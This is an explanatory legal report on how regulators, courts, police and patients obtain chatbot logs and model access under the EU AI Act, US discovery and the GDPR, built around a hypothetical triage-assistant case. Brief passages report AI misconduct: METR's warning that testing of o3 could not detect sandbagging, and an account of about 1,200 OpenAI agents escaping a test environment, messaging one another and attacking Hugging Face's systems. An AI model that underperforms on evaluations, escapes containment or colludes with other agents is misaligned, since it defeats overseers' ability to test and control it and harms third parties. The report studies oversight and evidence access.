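| Hospital group (deployer) | Monitor use, report risks and serious incidents, keep logs it controls for at least six months | Its own copy of the log, if it receives one; staff actions and outcomes | From the vendor: the full text of every conversation, kept for longer than six months |
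| Model provider | Document the model and agree in writing what help it will give; no duty to keep this system's logs | Hidden reasoning, classifier results and routing, if it stores them | To the vendor: notice of changes, and preservation of records when the vendor reports an incident |
| Cloud host | A written agreement if it supplies a service used in the system; no duty to keep this system's logs | Whatever the host's own settings retain | To the vendor: the same preservation duty, and a statement of which company holds the data |

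Suppose the man with asthma arrives on 10 January 2028. If the model provider keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days, it deletes its copy on 9 February. His sister complains on 24 February, 45 days after he arrived. The vendor must still have any log it controls, because it has to keep logs for at least six months, until 10 July, and may have to keep them longer if that is appropriate for a triage system. Whether that log includes his words depends on how Article 12 is read, which is unsettled, or on the contract.

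The complaint probably starts other duties too. A stay in intensive care is likely to count as serious harm to health, so once the hospital connects the stay with the assistant's advice, it must tell the vendor immediately and then the authority. The vendor must report as soon as it finds a link reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. Authorities can demand the logs that the vendor controls. If the assistant were also a medical device, most of this reporting would follow medical device law instead.

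If the sister complained in August, the vendor might already have deleted the conversation and could say that it had met the six-month minimum. The hospital would then have to argue that six months was not an appropriate period for a triage log, which is harder than enforcing a clause that names a longer one. A preservation clause with the model provider would not have helped in either case unless somebody had used it before 9 February. To make that possible, the hospital would need to tell the vendor within days, before anyone has complained, about every patient who deteriorates unexpectedly after the assistant advised waiting.

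## Obtaining logs and model access as a regulator

A regulator can demand records from companies it has no contract with, and fine those that refuse. If the sister of the man with asthma complains to a regulator, the investigation no longer depends on what the hospital negotiated. But the AI Act divides these powers between a national market surveillance authority, which supervises the vendor and the hospital, and the European Commission, which supervises the model provider, mostly through its AI Office. Neither clearly has the power to demand every record of one triage conversation.

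| Article | Who uses it | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Supervising authority | Logs the system provider controls; documents showing compliance | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| 73 | Supervising authority | Reports of serious incidents | 2 August 2026, with little effect before the dates above |
| 74 | Supervising authority | Documentation, development data and sometimes source code | As for Article 73 |
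| 77 | Equality bodies and other rights bodies | Information, through the supervising authority | 2 August 2026 |
| 75a | AI Office | Records of the systems it supervises itself, and orders to keep data | 2 August 2026 |
| 91 | Commission | Documents and information from model providers | 2 August 2026 |
| 92 | AI Office and Commission | Access to a model for evaluation | 2 August 2026 |
| 93 | Commission | Changes to a model, or its restriction or withdrawal | 2 August 2026 |

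### Requesting the logs of a high-risk system

*Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* (ai-act-law.eu) gives regulators the most direct power. On a reasoned request, the vendor must give the authority access to the assistant's automatically generated logs, "to the extent such logs are under their control". The same condition limits the vendor's duty to keep logs. The regulator therefore can't use Article 21 to get records the vendor doesn't control, including the hidden reasoning and the full classifier results.

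Article 21 covers only system providers, so the authority needs another power to obtain the hospital's copy. *Article 74* (from the European Commission's online copy of the amended Act) extends the EU's general law on product checks to AI systems and to everyone the Act regulates, including deployers. Under that law, authorities can demand documents and data, inspect premises and open investigations on their own initiative.

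Article 74 also gives authorities full access to the vendor's documentation and to the data sets it used to train, validate and test the system. They can obtain the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and testing, data and documents have proved insufficient. This material could show that the vendor never tested the assistant on asthma cases, but not what the assistant told anyone.

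An authority will often learn of a case from the vendor's own report of a serious incident under Article 73. According to activemind.legal, the authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days, which is short compared with the months that logs are kept. The reporting duty formally starts on 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* states, but the rules defining a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is hard to see which systems the duty could cover before then. The same site's *Article 21* gives the later dates for access to logs.

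### How rights bodies get information

Suppose an equality body suspects that the assistant gives less urgent ratings to patients who aren't writing in their first language. As first adopted, Article 77 would have let the body request documentation about listed high-risk systems directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the article days before it began to apply, and now requires the body to make its request through the market surveillance authority. The authority must respond without undue delay and, where necessary, get the material from the vendor or the hospital.

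The new procedure adds a step but has a wider scope. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* includes both versions, and the new one covers "any information or documentation" created or maintained under the Act, in machine-readable form. That arguably includes a log the Act requires the hospital to keep, but probably not one that exists only because of a contract. Rights bodies also keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

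If the documents are inconclusive, the equality body can ask the authority to organise technical testing of the system, and the authority must closely involve the equality body in that testing. For suspected discrimination, testing may be more useful than the log, because testers can send the same symptoms in fluent and in halting language and compare the ratings.

### When the evidence is with the model provider

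A national authority investigating the triage assistant may need information about the underlying model. Under Article 75(3), which the July amendment left in place, the authority can ask the AI Office to enforce access once it has made every appropriate effort to get the information itself. The AI Office then has at most 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the high-risk system breaks the rules.

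This process is too slow to recover the conversation itself. In the earlier timeline, the model provider deleted its copy on 9 February 2028, and the sister complained on 24 February. If the vendor learned of the incident that day and took the full 15 days it has to report, the authority would hear on 10 March. If the authority then sent a request to the AI Office a week later, it might not get an answer until 16 April, more than two months after the deletion.

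The request could still produce useful evidence. The model provider may know which snapshot was running when the patient arrived in January, whether it changed a classifier that month, and whether other customers reported the same fault. It might also keep a retired snapshot running long enough for the authority to repeat the conversation from the vendor's log, though Article 75(3) does not expressly require this.

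### Systems the AI Office supervises itself

If the model provider had built and sold the triage assistant itself, the AI Office would supervise the assistant instead of the national authority. The amended Article 75 gives the Office exclusive responsibility for systems built on a model from the same provider or another company in its group. The Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include regulated products, so national authorities would still supervise an assistant that was also a medical device. They would also supervise the hospital, as a deployer outside the provider's group.

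The new Article 75a gives the AI Office powers over these systems. It can ask for information by simple request, which the company may decline, or require it by binding decision. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, examine data on any medium, take copies, and seal records during an inspection. If a company resists, the AI Office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide annual turnover.

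The order to retain data is probably the most useful power for an investigation. The AI Office can require a company to keep everything the Office considers necessary for checking compliance, and Article 75a doesn't require it to open a formal investigation first. Early use matters because, when a national authority asks the AI Office to take up a case, the Office has up to four months to decide whether it will. Without a retention order, logs that a company deletes after 30 days would be lost well before the end of that period.

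### Requesting information about a general-purpose model

The triage vendor's supplier comes under separate rules because it provides only the model. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the European Commission can demand the documentation that model providers must prepare, and "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The law firm WSGR notes that providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the underlying duties.

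The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to dangers. The panel cannot compel anyone, so if it needs information from a model provider, it must send the Commission a substantiated request, and the Commission "may" then demand the information. An expert who suspected that a model had become more dangerous after an update would therefore have to persuade officials before seeing any evidence the provider held.

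Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can respond to a problem it finds by requesting that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider of one of the most powerful models offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

### Getting access to the model, step by step

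Sometimes documents aren't enough and the Commission has to examine the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out what that can mean in practice:

1. The AI Office consults the board of national representatives. It needs one of two grounds: the information it got under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or it is investigating a large-scale risk from one of the most powerful models.
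2. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about internal testing and safeguards.
3. The Commission adopts a decision naming the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a provider can't comply with a connection too slow for thousands of test questions.
4. The decision sets the level of access, which must suit the purpose of the evaluation. This can include the source code, the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can go as far as everything the provider's employees have, or further.
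5. The provider must supply the access on time, without technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider their contracts with model providers over at least the previous 12 months, and each expert must declare their interests. The provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

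The deeper levels of access matter because a model's answers can mislead a tester. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives an example in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). When the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's o3 model, it warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance by the model. METR couldn't have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning.

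Uuk also wanted the regulation to guarantee access to a model both with and without its safeguards, since testing with them shows the remaining risk to users and testing without them shows what the model can do. Article 2 of the final text doesn't mention versions without safeguards. Employee-level access would probably include them at most companies, but a provider could dispute that.

### Why the provider's log of the evaluator matters

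Under Article 2(3), the Commission can make the provider switch off any logging of the Commission's own access, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

Suppose the Commission's experts spend two weeks testing whether a model will help somebody attack a power grid. If the provider can read their prompts, it learns on the first day what the Commission suspects. It could then add a classifier that blocks those questions, and the experts would finish by testing a safer system than the one they started with. Uuk supported the provision for this reason. The provider wouldn't have to act in bad faith, because an engineer who sees a stream of dangerous requests may fix the problem as a matter of routine.

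However, switching off the log makes it harder for the provider to notice stolen credentials, and an account that can reach the weights of a powerful model is an attractive target for thieves. The provider also loses its own record of what the experts did, which it might need to challenge their findings. Article 2 doesn't expressly require the Commission to keep a log instead, but it would be wise to. If the Commission moves towards a fine, the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the documents on its file, and they will want the transcripts.

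### Whether model access includes past conversations

An evaluation under Article 92 lets the Commission test a model with new prompts, but it is less clear whether the Commission can also use it to read prompts that users have already sent.

The implementing regulation offers some support for a broad reading that includes stored conversations. Its list of possible access is open-ended and includes the hosting infrastructure, where those conversations may be. Employee-level access might include them as well. But Article 92 covers access to "the general-purpose AI model", and the regulation refers to the elements of the model that the evaluation needs. A stored conversation is a record of somebody using the model and is hard to describe as part of it. The power to inspect the system's state applies "during interaction with the model", which suggests that it refers to the experts' own sessions.

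Employee-level access could also be of little use for reading logs. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations the company retains from its most capable models, so an official with an ordinary employee's permissions couldn't either.

Article 91 is the safer basis, because "any additional information" can include conversations if the Commission needs them to assess the provider's compliance. That condition is easy to meet in some cases. For example, actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that providers of the most powerful models must track and report serious incidents, and the Commission could hardly check whether they do so without being able to ask for records of an incident.

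Such records can greatly change how a regulator understands an incident. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The first account described a single system straying from its task. Later investigations found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them had joined the attack. These records came from a test rather than from customers' use, but a regulator with only the first account would have misunderstood what happened.

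In the asthma case, the Commission would struggle to explain why it needed the conversation, because one bad triage suggestion doesn't show that the model provider broke any of its duties. It would have stronger grounds for requesting a sample of health conversations if it suspected a widespread danger, and the names could be removed first.

The Commission could combine the two powers by requesting real conversations under Article 91, then using Article 92 to rerun them on the same snapshot with the details varied. That would address the main weakness of outside tests like the one of ChatGPT Health, where nobody without OpenAI's records could tell which format resembled real use. But Article 91 covers only existing records and contains no order to retain data like the one in Article 75a, so a provider with zero data retention would have no conversations to supply.

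The Commission might try to fill that gap with the interim measures in Article 5 of the implementing regulation. These require urgency, a risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the provider has probably broken the Act. The regulation gives the example of keeping a model off the market, and an order to stop deleting evidence would be much milder. But it would be odd to require a finding of probable infringement before the Commission could preserve records that might be needed to prove the infringement.

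### The fine for refusing

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum fine for a model provider that ignores an information request or denies access at 1% of worldwide annual turnover or €7.5 million. But the European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single ceiling of 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher, and expressly applies it to both kinds of refusal and to incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, not €100 million.

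The lower figure probably comes from Article 99(5), which Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists separately as the penalty for giving false or incomplete information to national authorities and inspection bodies. This penalty also applies when a company misleads the AI Office about a system the Office supervises under Article 75.

A single fine may not make a company hand over its records quickly. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but, as Uuk pointed out, gives neither grounds nor a maximum for them. The AI Office therefore has a clearer power to impose daily penalties on a company for withholding information about its chatbot than for withholding information about its model.

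### The first requests and the AI Office's capacity

The Commission has started using Article 91. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the AI Office sent its first information requests to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models. A company can normally describe its security and copyright practices without handing over users' conversations, so we can't infer from these requests how the Commission will interpret Article 91 when it wants logs.

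In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office describes technical compliance dialogues as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers available where dialogue is not sufficient. Companies may be more candid in conversation than in a reply drafted by their lawyers, but routine deletion of logs continues during the dialogue.

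The AI Office may also lack the staff to do much more. Christoph describes the unit responsible for the most powerful models as small, and the pool of outsiders qualified to evaluate them as even smaller. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The July amendment then gave the AI Office more systems to supervise. The amendment entitles the Office to adequate resources, but the money is subject to the normal budget procedure and so isn't guaranteed. The Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but only after it has found a violation.

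Uuk objected that the draft regulation didn't require the Commission to publish its findings, and the chapter on evaluations in the final version doesn't either. Outsiders, such as a hospital using the model, might therefore never learn the result of even a thorough evaluation.

### The Grok order and American information demands

The Commission has already used a different law, the EU's Digital Services Act on online platforms, to preserve evidence about an AI system. In January 2026, after reports that Grok was generating sexualised images of women and children, it ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about the chatbot until the end of the year. The Commission did not yet have to show that X had broken any rule. Later that month, it opened a formal investigation under the Act. Ordering preservation first suits AI records, because model versions and usage logs can disappear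 while officials are still deciding whether to investigate.

The AI Office can now issue similar orders about AI that is part of a very large platform. The AI Act's own ban on systems that generate such images took effect on 2 December 2026. It can't apply to images from the previous winter, but records from that winter could help show that later images were foreseeable, which matters under the ban. However, according to the preamble to the Parliament and Council's amendment, evidence gathered under one of the two laws may be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so the AI Office can't use the Commission's file on X without that agreement.

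In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and xAI, to report on chatbots that act as companions. The orders asked how the companies test for harm to children before and after release, and what they do with information from users' conversations. The FTC can demand such reports for a general study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, whereas requests under Article 91 of the EU AI Act must relate to a provider's compliance or the scientific panel's work. But the reports are the companies' own accounts of their records, and the FTC would need other powers to check them against the logs.

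American authorities can also stop a model without obtaining any logs. Perez reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding, and Anthropic disputed that the problem was serious enough to justify the order. Perez argues that supervisors and independent evaluators need enforceable access to the evidence behind such decisions. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found that seven had binding requirements about stopping a system, but none fully set out what a company must preserve when it stops one.

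## Obtaining logs through courts and criminal investigations

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose records that no contract covers and no regulator has requested. In the United States, each side in a civil case can compel the other to hand over relevant records and answer questions under oath, a process called discovery. Courts in continental Europe have traditionally ordered much less disclosure. The best-documented attempts to obtain conversations from a chatbot company are therefore American, and the largest concerns newspaper articles rather than safety.

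A litigant may need up to six steps, and most of them give the records to very few people.

| Step | What it gives | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Deletion stops, but nobody reads anything yet | The litigant, later |
| Discovery | Relevant records, and sworn answers about them | The other side's lawyers and experts |
| Sampling | A random selection small enough to handle | The same people |
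| De-identification | Conversations without names and other identifying details | The users, whose identities it hides |
| Protective order | A ban on using the records outside the case | The company and its users |
| Unsealing | Public access to records filed with the court | Anyone |

Unsealing covers only what somebody has filed. A company can hand over millions of conversations in discovery without one of them ever becoming public.

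### The publishers' case against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and several other news organisations followed. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, describe the issue as whether chatbots built on millions of news articles now compete unfairly with the newspapers. OpenAI says that training on them is fair use, an exception in American copyright law. The publishers can show by testing that ChatGPT can repeat their articles, but they need its logs to show how often it does so for real users.

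In January 2025 they warned the court that OpenAI might be deleting those logs. According to Law360's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Output Preservation 'Unprecedented' Privacy Violation*, the court at first refused to order wholesale preservation, and asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. On 13 May Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence before trial, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. The order covered chats that users had chosen to delete as well as those due for deletion on OpenAI's own schedule.

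The two sides later agreed to end this duty as of 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside (*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). It must also keep data from accounts that the Times has flagged (Willison, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, 2025). But OpenAI wrote in an October update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. European users therefore can't count on an American lawsuit to have preserved their conversations.

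The publishers and OpenAI next disputed how many conversations the publishers could read. The publishers had asked for 120 million, from December 2022 to November 2024, and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then offered to search the 20 million and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required the whole sample. A week later, OpenAI (2025) asked her to withdraw that order and let the parties discuss narrowing the logs for relevance. She refused, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her rulings on 5 January 2026 as "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

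The court rejected OpenAI's main objections. It reasoned that conversations with no newspaper text in them could still matter because they might bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three privacy safeguards the court relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification and the protective order. OpenAI had also cited a case about wiretapped telephone calls, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose calls the government records, because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. He added that OpenAI had found no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

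De-identification is probably the weakest of the three safeguards. Software can remove a name and a telephone number, but a neighbour may still recognise a patient who describes a rare illness and a recent divorce. The protective order has to cover that risk, and it works only if the lawyers and experts obey it.

De-identification can also remove too much. When OpenAI delivered the sample of 20 million conversations in December 2025, its software had made more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation. At a hearing the next month, Wang told OpenAI that the data were "unusable". A version with fewer redactions arrived on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

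In March she ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, and to agree with the publishers on how to de-identify them. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs mattered because they predate a filter OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles.

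### What 20 million conversations can establish

The method for choosing the sample size came from another copyright case, in which music publishers led by Concord are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. Magistrate Judge Van Keulen (2025) ordered a random sample from six months of Claude's records. The order required every answer to come with its prompt and barred Anthropic from later arguing that the sample was unrepresentative.

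The judge settled on 5 million records, after Anthropic proposed 1 million and the music publishers proposed 25 million, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic's Olivia Chen's declaration* (2025). She also struck a paragraph by Anthropic's data scientist because it cited an article that doesn't exist. Anthropic's lawyers explained that they had used Claude to format the reference.

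Both sides were using a version of Cochran's formula, a standard way to work out how many records a sample needs:

*n* = *z*² × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* × *e*²)

Here *n* is the number of conversations to sample, *p* is the share of conversations that contain what is being looked for, and *e* is the acceptable error as a fraction of *p*. *z* sets the level of confidence, and is 1.96 for 95%. If one conversation in 10,000 asks for song lyrics and the acceptable error is 25% either way, the formula gives 614,595 conversations. Anthropic argued for that 25% margin and the music publishers for 5%. The judge chose about 11.3%, according to Midpage's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic*.

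At 95% confidence, the 20 million ChatGPT conversations would give these results:

| True share of conversations | Expected number in the sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | about 1.4% either way |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | about 4.4% either way |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | about 44% either way |

So the sample is excellent for measuring common events but poor for very rare ones. If the publishers searched it and found no copied articles, the true share of conversations containing them could still be as high as one in 6.7 million, or 3,000 in 20 billion. That rate might satisfy a judge in a copyright case, but 3,000 dangerous answers to people in a medical emergency would be a serious problem.

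This sample would be very useful to a safety evaluator. If one conversation in twenty were about health, it would contain a million health conversations in users' own words. However, the protective order restricts the sample to use in the lawsuit, and the removal of identifying details makes it nearly impossible to link a conversation to what happened to the user afterwards. Someone with access could measure how often ChatGPT told people with chest pain to wait, but not how many of them were harmed.

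The margins above also hold only if the sample is random. If OpenAI had already deleted some conversations, and those differed from the rest, a larger sample would not correct the resulting error.

### The sanctions motion of July 2026

In a motion filed on 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and kept deleting them after the May 2025 order. They say it also compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them, and destroyed nearly all its API logs. They also allege that some of the 20 million conversations chosen for the sample disappeared before OpenAI delivered them, and that OpenAI replaced them with others.

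According to the motion, replacements make up 10% of the sample, but the two figures it gives, over a million lost to deletion and 731,402 to a processing error, add up to closer to 9%. Replacing the missing tenth made no difference if it resembled the rest, but if it contained newspaper text ten times as often, the sample would show only about half the true rate. The publishers' expert believes that the sample has too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up articles online.

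The court had already ordered a test for this kind of distortion. Midpage's *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* describes two samples of 5 million rows each, from the month up to 14 May 2025. The first included every kind of conversation, while the second left out temporary and deleted chats. More newspaper text in the first sample would suggest that ordinary deletion had removed relevant evidence. OpenAI ran the test, but the results are blacked out in the public copy of the motion.

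The publishers' other main complaint is that OpenAI claimed it couldn't search its logs when it could. In May 2025 an OpenAI engineer, Vincent Monaco, swore that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for particular content. According to the motion, OpenAI had already assembled 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023, and had built tools to check how often its models repeated protected text. OpenAI replied in May 2026 that the publishers had been able to inspect that set since April 2025. That would weaken the charge of concealment, though the publishers could hardly be expected to recognise the set when nobody had explained its purpose to them.

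Most of this is one side's account, but Wang found in *Opinion & Order Re: Monaco Deposition* (2026) that Monaco was not sufficiently prepared to testify for the company and that its lawyers' objections had impeded a fair examination. She ordered him to testify again, and the publishers based their motion on that second testimony.

The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, to treat it as established that ChatGPT repeated their work substantially and systematically, to tell the jury so, and to award them their costs. US federal rules let a court remedy the loss of evidence if it has harmed the other side. But the court can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the company only if it finds that the company intended to deprive its opponent of them. That intent is harder to prove when records were deleted on a routine schedule that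 nobody switched off than when the company purged them deliberately, and the outcome of the dispute may depend on this point.

OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. In its formal response on 14 August, OpenAI argued that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practice in a heavily litigated case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). No ruling on the motion was publicly known by early December.

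O'Brien and Noveck report that the Times has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies. It got a readable sample of ChatGPT's outputs about two years after first requesting them. A patient who received one bad triage suggestion will have neither the money nor the time for this. The patient also needs the record of a single conversation, which a random sample of 20 million out of 20 billion would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of including.

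### The Tumbler Ridge conversations

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, and the attacker had opened another. Survivors, bereaved families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California for negligence. Their lawyers had the logs of the attacker's conversations, and OpenAI wanted the court to keep them sealed.

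The district judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused OpenAI's request on 3 December. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she held that OpenAI had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the tradition of public access to court records. She found a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the messages.

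OpenAI had offered three arguments. It pointed to the continuing police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed secrecy. It mentioned British Columbia's privacy law, but nobody there had asserted a privacy interest, though the question had been pending for at least a month. It also cited the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 American law that restricts when certain services may disclose their users' electronic communications. Corley replied that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

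OpenAI lost for lack of proof, so the ruling leaves open whether the Act can cover chatbots, and another company might argue the point better. The Act was written for services that carry messages between people, or that store and process data for customers. A message to ChatGPT goes to a machine that OpenAI itself runs, so OpenAI seems more like the message's recipient than its carrier. A saved chat history, though, looks more like data stored for a customer.

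Whether the Act covers chatbots also affects other lawsuits and police investigations. American courts have generally held that people suing each other can't use the Act's exceptions to get the content of messages from a service provider. If the Act covered chatbots, a bereaved family might have to get conversations from the user's own devices or account instead. But the Act also sets out when police need a warrant. If it doesn't apply, users lose that statutory protection and have to rely on the Constitution.

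Corley allowed narrow redactions. The conversations about weapons and explosives stay out of the public file for now, and the parties have 14 days to propose how to submit them under seal. According to *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026), the court also allowed some names to be withheld for safety. The judge refused to remove another sensitive category, as the plaintiffs had asked, because the case is partly about how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

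She set the release for 8 December. Lee, a Canadian lawyer writing that day, still described it as scheduled, and cited Global News.

Once the logs are public, anyone can study them without a contract or a court order. Researchers could use them to check whether ChatGPT's safeguards failed over a long series of conversations with one person, which single-question tests are bad at detecting. But they can't estimate how often this happens from logs that became public only because the conversations ended in a catastrophe. The publishers' sample is better suited to estimating frequency than to following one person's conversations, and the people who can read it must keep it confidential.

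### How police get chatbot records

Police can usually act faster than a civil litigant because they can freeze records before they have the right to read them. Lee describes the procedure in Canada, where an officer with reasonable grounds to suspect an offence can demand that a company preserve data under section 487.012 of the Criminal Code, without going to a judge. The officer then applies for a production order under section 487.014, which requires reasonable grounds to believe that an offence has taken place and that the data will provide evidence of it. Officers can also search a phone, where the conversation may still be in the app.

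American law has a similar first step for services covered by the Stored Communications Act. If the government asks, the provider must preserve existing records for 90 days, and the government can renew the request once. To read the content, investigators normally need a warrant from a judge who finds probable cause. In an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, the Act allows a provider to disclose content without a warrant but doesn't require it to. The provider therefore decides whether the danger is real, often within hours and based on the police's description.

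In the European Union, new rules on electronic evidence have applied since 18 August 2026. A judge in one member state can order a service provider's representative in another to produce content within ten days, or within eight hours if someone's life or safety is in imminent danger. A separate order requires the provider to preserve the data for 60 days. The rules cover communication services and services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. Whether a chatbot meets that description is debatable.

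Police investigating the triage assistant would normally have to go to the hospital first. Under these EU rules, orders go to the organisation that decides how the data are used. Police can go to its supplier only if they can't identify that organisation or if approaching it might harm the investigation. A criminal inquiry into the hospital's own negligence could be such a case, though the supplier could produce only data it had not yet deleted.

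Published figures suggest that government requests for user data were rare at first. OpenAI reported 71 in the second half of 2024, when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and disclosed information from 132 accounts. The number of requests has probably grown since. These counts also show little about what police received, because one request might produce an email address and another two years of conversations.

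Police records don't help outside evaluators much. Investigators collect them to prove what a person did, so they may never ask which model version answered or whether a classifier failed. A transcript becomes public only if prosecutors use it in court.

### What a user or a bereaved family can request

People in the EU can see their own conversations without a lawsuit, because Article 15 of the GDPR gives everyone the right to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them. Users of a consumer chatbot can ask the company that runs it, and ChatGPT also lets users export their history. The man with asthma can ask the hospital for his conversation with the triage assistant.

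A patient who asks for his records doesn't have to explain why he wants them. In a German case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a dentist had to give a patient who suspected bad treatment a first copy of his records free of charge, even if he meant to use it to sue. In another case that year, the court held that a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data, so a hospital can't send only a summary if the patient needs the full text to understand the data.

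The right covers only data about him, so he should get his message and the assistant's answer, but not other patients' conversations. The vendor may object that the system prompt is a trade secret and isn't data about him. He also needs to act before the records are deleted. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, he can require the hospital to keep his data if it no longer needs them but he needs them for a legal claim. This is the nearest thing a patient has to a preservation order, and he can request it by letter. He should send that letter before he asks for the copy, or together with that request, because the hospital has a month to reply and can extend that by two more if the request is complex.

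His sister can make these requests only with his authority. If he had died, the GDPR would no longer protect his data, and her rights would depend on national law. Spain lets relatives and heirs request access to a dead person's data, unless the person or the law forbade it. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that parents had inherited their daughter's contract with Facebook and could read the messages in her account. They wanted to know whether her death was suicide. A family could make the same argument about a chatbot account, but a hospital patient has no account to inherit. His family would have to rely on national rules about access to medical records, which would cover the log only if it were part of his record.

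### Disclosure under the new Product Liability Directive

If the man sues in Europe, a new law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products, gives him a modest version of American discovery. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states had to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies only to products that go on the market after that date. An assistant already on sale by then remains under the 1985 directive, which has no such disclosure rule.

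Under the new directive the injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that anybody was careless. The difficulty is that the proof of a defect may be in the manufacturer's records, and Articles 9 and 10 deal with that in stages:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
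2. The claimant asks the court to order disclosure, and the defendant must then disclose the relevant evidence "at its disposal".
3. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protects trade secrets, for example by restricting who may see a document. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form.
4. If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
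5. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption.

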